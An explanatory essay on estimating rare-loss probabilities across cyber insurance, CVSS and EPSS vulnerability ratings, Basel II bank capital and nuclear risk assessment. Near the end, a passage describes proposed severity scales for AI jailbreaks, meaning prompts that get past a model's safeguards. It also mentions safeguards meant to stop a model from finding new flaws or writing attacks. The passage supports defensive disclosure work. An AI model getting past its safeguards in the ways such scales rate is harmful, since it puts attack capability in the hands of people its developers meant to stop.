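The cyber insurance market can be profitable even if insurers can't tell one customer's risk from another's, because overpriced policies offset underpriced ones across thousands of customers. In 2024, loss ratios ranged from 9 to 96 per cent even among the 20 largest groups. One year of data isn't enough to tell how much of that range came from skill and how much from luck.

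Still, insurers learn from their mistakes faster than most people who estimate cyber risk. With tens of thousands of claims a year and policies that typically last 12 months, they discover that a price was too low and can soon raise it, so the initial guesses in the filings mattered less. An AI developer that estimated the yearly chance of a catastrophe would have no comparable stream of small losses to correct its estimate, and insurers have none for their own worst years either.

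### When many customers claim at once

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers like the information firm above, each paying 3,630 dollars and each with a 1.5 per cent chance of a breach. It should expect 15 claims a year, and in about 19 years out of 20 it will have between 8 and 23. If each claim costs 170,000 dollars, its 3.63 million dollars in premiums cover that range reasonably well.

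Now suppose that each customer's separate risk is only 1 per cent, but half of the customers depend on the same cloud provider, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of a failure that leads all 500 to claim. The expected number of claims is still about 15 a year. The insurer will have around ten in most years, but more than 500 in a year when the provider fails. Those claims would cost at least 85 million dollars, or more than 23 years of premiums. The insurer also has an 82 per cent chance of going 20 years without such a failure, and during that time it will appear from its records to be charging too much.

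*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) uses different mathematics depending on how losses are connected. Ordinary actuarial methods suit accidents inside one company. They can be extended to weaknesses that many firms share, such as a flaw in common software, by letting the frequency of attacks rise and fall together across firms. Malware that spreads from firm to firm is harder to model, because the analyst has to represent the network and the way attackers and defenders respond to each other. An insurer can limit its exposure to a hurricane by covering houses in several regions, but cyber losses have no such simple geographic boundary.

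An actuary in Nurse's focus group said that an insurer with a thousand policies needs to know whether all its customers use Amazon's cloud service and how much they rely on it, but that insurers often did not know. A shared supplier can also cause widespread disruption without an attack, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world in July 2024.

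Insurers pass much of this risk to reinsurers, the companies that insure them. NAIC reports that reinsurers took on roughly 50 to 65 per cent of worldwide cyber premiums in 2022, and that five of them hold about 62 per cent of the reinsurance market. Reinsurance helps spread the loss when one customer is hit, but losses from an event that hits every customer end up with the same few firms.

### NotPetya and the war exclusions

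The best test so far came in June 2017, when malware known as NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and destroyed data on their machines. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. Insured losses passed $3 billion, and much of this fell on property policies whose insurers had never priced the risk of a cyberattack. The industry calls this "silent cyber", meaning cover a policy provides because its wording does not exclude it.

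The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, but its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in a decision made public in January 2022. The judge held that the exclusion referred to traditional warfare, and noted that insurers had not changed the wording although they knew that states carried out cyberattacks. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, and the parties settled in early 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case. The food company Mondelez sued its insurer, Zurich, over a claim of about $100 million and settled in 2022 without a ruling.

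Insurers responded by rewriting their contracts. In August 2022 the insurance market Lloyd's of London told its members that, starting in March 2023, their standalone cyber policies must exclude certain losses from state-backed attacks, including attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function.

With an exclusion, the insurer doesn't have to estimate how likely such an attack is. The customer keeps the risk and also faces a new uncertainty about whether anyone will be able to prove who was behind an attack. Similarly, with lower limits, the insurer no longer needs to know how bad the worst loss could be. Pain and Romanosky accept that some cyber risks are uninsurable because the possible losses are too large or too uncertain.

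### Catastrophe models and bonds

Insurers still need to estimate their worst years, if only to decide how much money to hold in reserve. They use catastrophe models, which several specialist firms sell. The modellers list possible disasters, such as a long failure at a major cloud provider or ransomware that spreads through popular software. They give each a yearly frequency, work out which of the insurer's customers it would affect and for how long, and add up the claims. They then run simulations to produce a loss exceedance curve, as in a FAIR analysis.

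The frequencies come largely from judgement, since hardly any such disasters have happened, and different firms' models give quite different answers. In 2023 the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter compared leading models on the worldwide cyber insurance market, where insurers then collected about 14 billion dollars a year in premiums. The models' estimates of a one-in-200-year loss ranged from about 16 to 33 billion dollars, a gap larger than a year's premiums. Even if the models had agreed, they might have shared the same mistakes.

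The reinsurer Gen Re argues that much extreme cyber risk, like that from AI, has no known probability. It compares two urns of 20 marbles. If the first holds one amber marble, the chance of drawing it is one in 20, and a fair price for a bet that pays 100 dollars is 5 dollars. If nobody knows how many amber marbles the second holds, Gen Re says nobody can price the bet. In practice, this is a little too strong, because people would probably sell the second bet for a high enough price, and investors have done something similar by buying cyber catastrophe bonds.

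Investors in a cyber catastrophe bond put up money, which a separate company holds in safe assets. In return, they receive interest and a regular payment from the insurer. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the insurer keeps some or all of the money. Beazley, a specialist insurer, arranged the first such bond in January 2023, raising $45 million to help if claims from a single event exceeded $300 million. Other insurers followed, although NAIC describes the bonds as still a small part of the market. Worldwide cyber premiums passed $16 billion in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026).

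*A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) traces the bonds' development alongside reinsurance and parametric insurance, which pays a set sum when a measurable event happens, such as a cloud region going offline. Some bonds also use such a trigger, while others depend on the insurer's own claims or on losses across the industry. A measurable trigger avoids disputes over the size of a loss, but the insurer may suffer a disaster for which the bond doesn't pay because the trigger wasn't met.

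Investors look at the modelled probability of a loss before they buy a bond, but they do not have to believe it. Suppose a model puts the yearly chance of losing the whole investment at 1.5 per cent, and the bond pays 10 per cent a year above a safe rate of interest. Investors would roughly break even if the true chance were 9 per cent, six times the modelled figure, so someone who thinks the true chance is three times that figure can still expect a profit. The price therefore includes payment for both the risk and investors' doubts about the model, and nobody can separate the two from the price alone. Both sides can still use the model's figure as a starting point for bargaining.

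## Two ratings for software flaws: CVSS and EPSS

Cyber catastrophes are too rare to check a model against, but attackers use individual software flaws every day. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes two free ratings of these flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. Comparing them shows what difference it makes, within a single field, whether a rating is a severity score or a probability.

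Teams need a rating because they can't fix every flaw. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the public catalogue of flaws grew by 25,068 in 2022, while the typical company fixed only 15.5 per cent of its open flaws in a month. Since mid-2016, attack sensors had recorded attempts on only 6.4 per cent of all published flaws. A team that could pick out those flaws could safely leave most of the others for later.

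### How CVSS produces a score

An analyst answers eight questions about a flaw. Five cover how an attacker would use it, such as whether the attack works over the internet and whether a user has to click on something. The other three cover the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. The answers are ordinal, such as "none", "low" and "high", but version 3.1 of CVSS gives each one a fixed number. If the damage stays within the flawed component, the formula is:

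exploitability = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A are the three kinds of damage, and a flaw that does no damage scores 0. For example, a flaw might let anyone on the internet easily take over a system completely, without an account or a user's help. Its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9. Each kind of damage counts as 0.56, so its impact is about 5.9. Its score is 9.8, or "critical".

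An expected loss multiplies likelihood by impact, but CVSS adds its exploitability and impact parts. A flaw that lets an attacker take over a system scores 6.0 even if the attacker must physically reach the machine, already have an administrator's privileges, get a user's help and overcome further obstacles, which together reduce the exploitability part to 0.1. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet read a little confidential data scores only 5.3.

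The constants 8.22 and 6.42 look arbitrary. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) explains that the maintainers sorted some real flaws into five levels of severity, chose a range of scores for each level, and built an equation to fit. The maintainers did not publish enough information for others to repeat the exercise, so Mell and colleagues asked 12 of them to compare 66 types of flaw, which cover 90 per cent of the flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database. They then compared the CVSS scores with the nearest set of scores that agreed with the group's combined judgement. The average difference was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40.

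So the formula reproduces its maintainers' opinion well. The study did not test whether that opinion predicts attacks or losses. (Version 4 of CVSS, published in 2023, replaced the formula with a table based on expert rankings.)

### Severity mistaken for risk

*CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* objects that the formula lacks justification and that the scores do not correlate with which flaws attackers use. Other critics worry more about how people use the scores. According to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University argued that too many organisations use the base score, the formula's output, to decide how much risk a flaw poses to them. The base score does not reflect whether criminals have started using the flaw or what the affected machine does. CVSS has additional questions that cover these factors, but Jacobs and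 colleagues note that only base scores are available on a large scale.

Art Manion, who contributed to CVSS, argued in *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017) that people misused it because they were looking for free and reliable information for risk decisions and found severity "with numbers".

Ratings of the same flaw also vary. In late 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA scored a flaw in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, at 9.1 (critical). Curl's own security team had rated it low, according to the blog post *CVSS is dead to us*. When 59 evaluators rated the same flaws a second time, 68 per cent of them gave different severity ratings. A CVSS score is therefore less precise than its decimal point suggests.

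### How EPSS predicts attacks

EPSS forecasts whether someone will try to exploit a flaw. Its developers collect records from several organisations that run network sensors and decoy computers around the world. For version 3, they had 6.4 million observations covering 12,243 flaws between July 2016 and December 2022. Each observation records that someone tried to exploit a particular flaw on a particular day.

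EPSS uses a machine learning model to find patterns that distinguish flaws under attack from the rest. The model uses 1,477 facts about each flaw, including its age, the software's maker, whether anyone has published code to exploit it, and how often people mention it on Twitter. The inputs also include the answers to the CVSS questions. FIRST recalculates the probabilities daily, so a flaw's score can jump when working attack code appears.

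Jacobs and colleagues trained version 3 on data up to the end of October 2022. To test it, they predicted which flaws attackers would try to exploit in the 30 days from 1 December and compared the predictions with the sensor records. The probabilities were well calibrated. For example, attackers tried to exploit about one in ten of the flaws with a score near 10 per cent.

The researchers also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, counting an attack as 1 and no attack as 0. EPSS scored 0.0162, where 0 is perfect. Because attacks are rare, even a crude forecast can get a low score. Sensors recorded attempts on almost 8,000 of about 192,000 flaws that month, so a forecaster who gave every flaw a 4 per cent chance would have scored about 0.04, more than twice the EPSS score.

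### Choosing which flaws to fix

Jacobs and colleagues used three measures to compare rules for choosing which flaws to fix. Effort is the share of all published flaws that a rule selects. Coverage is the share of attacked flaws that the rule selects, and efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers tried to use.

| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 9.1 or more | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
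| EPSS, with similar effort | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| CVSS of 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% | – |
| EPSS of 8.8% or more | 7.3% | 82% | – |
| EPSS of 36% or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| Flaws that let an attacker run code | 17% | 48% | 11.4% |
| CISA's list of known exploited flaws | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

A team using EPSS can fix as many attacked flaws as it would by fixing everything that CVSS rates high or critical, with one-eighth of the work. Even the simple rule of fixing flaws that let an attacker run code does better than fixing those with the highest CVSS scores, with similar effort.

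The figures in the top row are not quite consistent. If 6.1 per cent of the roughly 28,000 chosen flaws were attacked, that is about 1,700, which is less than a quarter of all attacked flaws, not the third shown. Both figures are far below the coverage of EPSS but above the 15 per cent that a random choice would catch, so "no correlation" is too harsh a description of CVSS.

The comparison favours EPSS in one respect, because it measures only what EPSS is designed to predict. It counts a flaw that could shut down a hospital the same as one that exposes a list of file names. EPSS estimates the probability of an attack but not the harm, so it gives only half of a quantitative risk estimate. The developers of EPSS also ran the test themselves. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that FIRST does not share the underlying data or the model's code, although anyone can download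 the daily scores and compare them with other records of attacks.

These results are for version 3, which FIRST replaced with a fourth version in March 2025.

### Why EPSS spread and CVSS stayed

The first version of EPSS already predicted attacks better than CVSS. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) reports that a team using it could fix 61 flaws and get the same coverage as fixing all 432 flaws with a CVSS score of 10. But users had to enter 16 facts about each flaw in a spreadsheet, and the result was the chance of an attack in the first year after the flaw's publication, while teams plan their repairs about a month ahead. Although it predicted attacks better, Jacobs and colleagues report that limitations of this version held back its adoption.

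With version 2, the work moved to FIRST and the forecast period was shortened to 30 days. The scores are free, and *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) notes that organisations can download them in bulk or have their existing security software fetch them. Users don't have to estimate anything or collect figures from other departments, as they would for a FAIR analysis. EPSS also reduces their overall workload, unlike FIPS 65 and FAIR, which add to it.

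EPSS scores are easier to trust because attacks are frequent enough for the developers to check thousands of outcomes a month. No company can check forecasts of its own thefts against that many outcomes. Managers may also find an EPSS score easier to accept because it comes from outside the company, so nobody inside has to defend it.

Security teams could adopt EPSS without giving up CVSS. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes defenders using CVSS for severity, EPSS for likelihood, and other data. A team that already has a list of flaws sorted by CVSS score can add EPSS as another column. That column is also easy to ignore, so the presence of EPSS scores in a security tool does not prove that anyone acts on them.

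Rules also keep CVSS in use. The payment card industry adopted it in 2007 and required merchants to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more, however unlikely an attack was. In the United States, two CISA practices also work without a predicted probability. CISA requires federal agencies to fix the flaws on its list of those known to have been exploited, and it uses a framework, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, that gives staff a decision instead of a score.

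This history supports both explanations for the slow uptake of quantitative methods. Security teams voluntarily adopted probabilities once EPSS provided good ones for free, which suggests that poor estimates had been an obstacle. But CVSS, the weaker rating, stayed in use partly because standards named it.

### What EPSS misses

The sensors detect only the attacks they have been programmed to detect. They mostly watch computers connected directly to the internet, so they are less likely to pick up attacks on factory controls, cars or medical devices. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* also warns that flaws in some kinds of equipment get very low EPSS scores. A low score may mean that attackers aren't interested in the flaw, or that nobody is monitoring the equipment for attacks. Spies who use a flaw against a few chosen victims are also much harder to spot than criminals who scan the whole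 internet.

The sensors record attempts whether or not they succeed, and the records don't show whether an attempt came from a criminal or a researcher running a test. A company also can't read the score as its own chance of a break-in, because the score covers attempts anywhere in the world and doesn't take into account any defences the company has. Suppose a server has 50 flaws, each with a score of 1 per cent. If they are independent, the chance that someone tries to exploit at least one of them, on any system in the world, is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent.

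EPSS scores only published flaws, and this gap could grow as AI models get better at finding new ones. Anthropic designed safeguards for Claude Fable 5 to block it from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and from generating working attacks automatically. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an attack from a public report or a security update. If AI makes this much faster, an EPSS model trained on last year's attacks will give scores that are too low until its developers retrain it. The developers should see the errors within weeks, at least for attacks that the sensors detect.

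### A CVSS-style scale for AI jailbreaks

AI developers are now considering a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating that would cover the capability a jailbreak provides, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

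Anthropic had proposed an industry-wide scale for jailbreaks on 30 June, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, and set out an early draft in a follow-up post. The draft is separate from the Forum's proposal but covers similar ground, and it shows how such a scale can work. It scores a jailbreak used for cyberattacks on four points:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
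- how many different targets or tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

The scores add up to a level from 0, "informational", to 4, "critical". A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is automatically rated level 0. Reviewers can raise the final level if they think the total understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

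This design lets the rating change with events, which avoids one weakness of the CVSS base score. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw. Today it would rate 0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

The criticism of the arithmetic does apply to Anthropic's scale. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", with each level several times more serious than the one below. Adding scores would then make sense if each point stood for a known multiple, as in FIPS 65. But there is no unit for how easy a jailbreak is to find, so nobody can check that one point for it adds as much severity as one point for added capability. A jailbreak that gives experts a lot of help with one task could get the same total as one that gives them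 slight help with many.

People could also mistake the level for a measure of risk, but it does not estimate how many attackers will use the jailbreak or how much harm they will do. Raters may also disagree, and some have a stake in the result. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reports that AI labs contest the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders find and set their own timetables for fixing them. Anthropic's rule against lowering the final level would not help if the lab had already given low scores on the four points.

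Developers might be able to build an equivalent of EPSS for jailbreaks. They run their most capable models on their own servers, so they can look for known techniques in the requests they receive. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that its members already have a mechanism for sharing information. If members pooled their counts of jailbreak attempts, they could predict which new jailbreaks would spread in the next 30 days and check the predictions a month later. They would still miss people who run openly published models on their own computers, and the counts would not measure how much harm followed.

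## When regulators required probabilities: banks and nuclear plants

Banks and nuclear plants began to put probabilities on rare disasters largely because of their regulators, whereas security teams downloaded EPSS scores without a regulator having to make them. In 2004 the Basel Committee, through which central banks and bank supervisors agree international rules, issued Basel II. It let large banks use their own models to decide how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses) to hold against losses from fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. In 2016 the Committee proposed ending this use of banks' own models. The US nuclear regulator backed away from its first big probability study in less than four years, but it soon returned to the method, and plants still use it.

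### Capital for a one-in-1,000-year loss

Basel II calls these losses operational risk. The categories in the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019) run from forgery to natural disasters and include hacking damage and stolen information, so a bank's estimate had to cover cyber losses too.

Under the simplest method in Basel II, a bank had to hold capital equal to 15 per cent of its average gross income, so a bank averaging 10 billion dollars a year held 1.5 billion. Under the Advanced Measurement Approach, the bank calculated the amount with its own model. The capital had to cover losses in all but the worst year in 1,000, a confidence level of 99.9 per cent. The Committee let banks choose their models but required four kinds of information: at least five years of the bank's own losses, losses at other firms, experts' scenarios of severe events, and an assessment of the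 bank's controls. Most banks simulated the number and size of losses in a year, much as a FAIR analyst does.

US regulators required large banks to use the approach (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, 2015). Banks elsewhere could choose. According to Shevchenko and Peters (*Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II*, 2013), people expected the approach to require less capital than the standard formula, which gave banks a reason to adopt it, though some regulators capped the saving, for example at 25 per cent.

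The rules led banks to collect a great deal of data on operational losses. Most had not recorded these losses before, because doing so was expensive and nobody required it. By 2015 a data-sharing group called ORX had 65 member firms and records of about 350,000 losses. Companies have often considered their cyber losses too sensitive to share, but banks shared data on their operational losses when they needed outside data to comply with a rule.

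These records were still far too short to check a one-in-1,000-year figure. Over 15 years, a bank has a 98.5 per cent chance of not seeing such a bad year if its estimate is right, and still an 86 per cent chance if the estimate is so low that such years really come once a century. So 15 years without a disaster are almost no evidence about whether the model works. Supervisors could have learned more by looking at all 65 firms together. Over 15 years they should have seen about one such year if the models were right and about ten if the true rate was ten times higher. But this test assumes that bad years at different banks are independent, and the 2008 financial crisis led to lawsuits against many banks at once.

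Shevchenko and Peters calculate that, for a typical pattern of losses, a bank would need about 100,000 years of records to read the figure directly from its data with 10 per cent accuracy. Banks instead fitted a curve to the losses they had and extended it. Suppose a bank has one serious loss a year on average, and half of these cost more than 1 million dollars. Two lognormal curves might fit its 15 years of data:

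| | Narrower curve | Wider curve |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | 1 million dollars | 1 million dollars |
| Expected number of losses over 10 million in 15 years | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Loss exceeded once in 1,000 years | about 480 million dollars | about 2.3 billion dollars |

The bank can hardly tell from its records whether to expect two large losses or three, but the difference changes its capital almost fivefold. Ames and colleagues show the same problem in data from a real, unnamed US bank. Capital estimates of $500 million, $1 billion and $5 billion all fitted that bank's losses about equally well.

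### Why the Basel Committee withdrew the approach

US regulators tied the models closely to recorded losses because they feared that, if experts chose between such curves by judgement, a bank could argue for a lower capital requirement. Ames and colleagues report that banks widely believed scenarios and assessments of controls could raise their required capital but never lower it, so they expected no reward for improving their controls.

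Recorded losses also had drawbacks. When one bank paid a large fine, the loss entered the shared data and could raise the capital that other banks' models required. For example, penalties for rigging LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, could affect a bank that had never helped set the rate. That bank would struggle to prove the loss was irrelevant, because ORX removed the details to protect its members.

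Ames and colleagues were not neutral. Two worked for the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, and the bank State Street supported Scott's part in the work. Of the eight US banks they compared, State Street had the largest share of its capital requirement in operational risk, at 32 per cent. But the Basel Committee also lost faith in the models. In *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), it blamed the complexity of the modelling approach and the wide range of modelling practices, which made banks hard to compare and reduced confidence in their capital ratios.

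The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) adds that banks have an incentive to minimise their risk figures when their own models determine how much capital they must hold. It also says that capital requirements for operational risk had been too low to cover some banks' losses in the crisis, and that internal models do not predict misconduct fines well. The data could not show who was right when banks complained that the figures were too high and supervisors had seen some that were too low.

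The replacement multiplies a figure that rises with a bank's income by a factor based on the bank's losses over the past ten years, and does not use the bank's own model. It is the only method left in the current version of the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*.

Critics said the 2016 proposal kept the faults of the previous approach but lost its benefits. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, simulated banks whose true risk never changed and found that their required capital could more than double from one year to the next. They also objected that the formula ignores future threats and gives banks a reason to hide losses, since each loss a bank reports can raise its required capital for years.

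*Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope, 2016) found that the formula barely responds to risk. The capital required of two banks of similar size would differ by at most 50 per cent, even if one had the safest pattern of losses and the other the most dangerous. A model like the old ones could require 30 times as much capital from one as from the other. The formula would protect some banks only against a one-in-100-year loss and others against a one-in-a-million-year loss.

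Mignola and colleagues, who worked at two large banks, also found in simulations that a bank's own model gave steadier results than the formula. But they generated the losses from a lognormal curve and then fitted a lognormal curve to them. A real bank does not know which type of curve its losses follow, so the test made internal models look better than they were. Simpler rules stopped capital from depending on each bank's own estimate of the worst year in 1,000, though that year remained just as hard to estimate.

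### Fault trees and event trees

Nuclear engineers also had to estimate the probability of disasters that had never happened. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran US weapons reactors, proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small failures and combining their probabilities. Eight months later the company realised it could not get realistic probabilities for a whole accident, but it kept studying how often individual parts and systems failed. One difficulty was that General Electric's statisticians were unfamiliar with reactors and its engineers with statistics, according to *WASH-1400* (Bartel 2016), a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In the 1960s a contractor estimated that a reactor would have a catastrophic accident between once in 100 million years and once in 10 quadrillion years. The government recognised that these figures were far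 too optimistic.

Better tools came from the missile and aircraft industries. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the broken parts or human errors that could cause it. If any one of several faults is enough to cause the failure, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate when they are small. If all of the faults must occur together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities.

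Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity once in 20 years and has two emergency generators. When needed, a generator fails to start 1.2 per cent of the time, and its cooling pump fails 0.8 per cent of the time. If both generators fail, operators have a 10 per cent chance of failing to restore power before the fuel is damaged.

one generator fails: 0.012 + 0.008 = 0.02

both fail: 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

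fuel damage: 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1 = 0.000002 per year

That is once in 500,000 years if the generators fail independently, but the same careless mechanic might have serviced both. If one failure in 20 has a cause that disables both generators, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0014, and fuel damage becomes more than three times as likely. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and the 1960s estimates were so low partly because analysts could not account for them.

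The calculation also helps the plant choose a remedy. A third generator would reduce the risk by only about a quarter, because the mechanic could disable that one too. If separate maintenance crews halved the share of failures that affect both generators, the risk would fall by about a third, probably for less money. This ranking stays the same even if the plant loses outside power ten times as often as the analyst thought, because that rate multiplies the risk equally under every option. The one-in-1,000-year loss from a bank's model does not show which safeguard to buy.

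### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lead the first full study of this kind. The commission had a political reason for wanting the study. A 1957 report had described the terrible consequences of a major accident without giving a credible probability of one. The commission had not published a more alarming update, and a senator was asking to see it.

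More than 50 people worked on the Reactor Safety Study for about three years. They examined two reactors and found that accidents were more likely than experts had thought but usually less harmful. Small leaks of cooling water, human errors and power failures mattered more than expected, while the rupture of a large pipe, which designers had worried about most, mattered less.

The agency's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, presented the early results to Congress in 1974 and compared the chance of a major accident with drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Unlike poker odds, which can be calculated exactly, the study's probabilities were very uncertain. Congress abolished the agency that year and gave its regulatory work to the new NRC. The NRC published the final study in October 1975, with a summary written in the same confident tone.

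After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The panel's September 1978 report praised the fault trees and recommended wider use of the methods. But it found that the study had understated its uncertainty, relied on unrealistic evacuation plans, and not properly considered earthquakes, fires and human error. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and warned against uncritical use of absolute risk figures. A senior official recalled that the decision had "a chilling effect on the staff", according to the NRC historian's account in *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011).

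Two months later, the cooling system failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open while the controls showed it as closed, so operators did not realise that the reactor was losing water, and part of the core melted. Regulators had had the study's findings for more than three years, including that small leaks and operator error were important causes of meltdowns. After the accident, official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and the NRC gradually brought it back.

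The method succeeded only after more than 20 years of failed attempts and an accident that happened to fit the Reactor Safety Study's findings. An accident that began with an earthquake might have ended its use. The method's later success can make this history look inevitable, as the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* points out.

### The numerical goals

In 1986 the NRC adopted two numerical safety goals, which an NRC staff paper quotes in full:

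- For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

If one person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, for example, the first goal limits the extra risk from a reactor accident to one in 2 million. The NRC told its staff in 1990 to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough", according to another staff paper, NRC (1998). Staff usually work with stand-ins that are easier to calculate, such as a limit of one case of serious core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. (One reactor operating for a year is one reactor-year.)

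The goals were policy rather than regulation, so missing them did not break the law. In 1995 the NRC issued a policy statement endorsing wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, the general name for these methods. A 1998 guide explained how plant owners could use the results to support changes to their licences. The NRC combines the probabilities with engineering judgement, and plants must still meet design rules that do not depend on them. Its mandate was therefore less strict than the one for American banks, whose required capital was calculated directly from the model.

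### Did nuclear estimates understate accidents?

Critics have long argued that the estimates were too low. The campaign group WISE International objects that the Reactor Safety Study examined only two designs and extended the results to almost 100 reactors. It also says the study assumed that builders had followed the designs flawlessly and that parts did not deteriorate with age.

The accident record gives the critics some support. The study put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. By the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years, so the study's rate implied 0.7 meltdowns. Five cores melted at least partly in the three best-known accidents alone: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

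Defenders can reply that the study covered American reactors, not Chernobyl's Soviet design, and that a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. That leaves two accidents where the study implied an expected 0.7. Even if the study's rate were correct, chance would produce at least two about one time in six. Bartel quotes a stronger defense from Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis panel and later ran the NRC's research office. Budnitz said that, four decades later, the study had missed no important accident sequence and its frequencies were "more or less right".

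This reply is only partly convincing, because after any accident someone can find a reason why the estimate did not apply. The tsunami was also a huge common-cause failure, and an estimate that leaves out such events is too low even if its figures for pumps and valves are accurate. The Lewis panel had criticised the study's treatment of earthquakes and fires for similar reasons. It is safer to conclude that the total frequencies are rough and may be several times too low, while the lists of weaknesses have been more reliable.

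### Why the nuclear method lasted

Nuclear analysts could check the parts of their calculation but not the total. If 100 reactors each test two generators every month, that is 2,400 tests a year, and a failure rate of 2 per cent produces about 48 failures. An analyst who assumed 0.5 per cent would soon discover the mistake. Banks had many small losses to study, but they could learn little from a thousand card frauds about the size of the next fine for misconduct.

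Reactors also change slowly, so last year's failure rates for a pump usually still apply. Banks change their products and staff all the time, and their largest losses depended on what prosecutors and courts decided to punish. Unlike a failing pump, a fraudster or hacker might also choose the moment that would do the most harm.

Bank and nuclear regulators both had the right to inspect the models, but the nuclear regulator had more to compare them with. The NRC could check a plant's figures against those for similar equipment elsewhere, and in 1990 it published a large risk study of its own. The Basel Committee required banks to open their models to supervisors, but each bank could choose which curves to fit to its losses. Ames and colleagues found that very different curves could fit the same losses, so a supervisor who suspected a bank of picking the curve that suited it could not easily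 prove it.

Plants could also use the results without trusting the total. The NRC's staff used the Reactor Safety Study to find rules that were too strict and others that were too weak. Plants can also work out how much it matters that an emergency pump has been broken for some time, an example from *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticizes the industry. Similarly, experts in banks' scenario workshops often thought of new ways to control a risk. But the regulation rested on a single total, the least reliable part of the work.

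Finally, banks benefited much more directly from a low estimate than nuclear plants did. A bank that cut its estimate by 1 billion dollars could need about 1 billion less in capital. A nuclear plant with a low estimate can ask the NRC to relax a requirement, which may also save money, but it has to justify each change and the NRC can refuse.

Nuclear experts gave in to this temptation too. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted a low risk estimate to reassure the public, and its successor, the NRC, had to disown the resulting summary. The NRC's historian argues that the method improved safety once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were already safe. This is the regulator's own account of its success, but it fits the record. The study's overall odds caused the scandal in 1979, and the method came back into use because of the weaknesses the study had listed.

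## How AI labs' safety frameworks state acceptable risk

The NRC gave nuclear plants numerical goals and could check their calculations. AI companies mostly write their own limits, in frontier safety frameworks that they can revise. Most of these limits describe what a model can do. Some companies also say how much harm would count as a disaster, but none of the five compared here states the highest probability of disaster it would accept.

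### The thresholds of five companies

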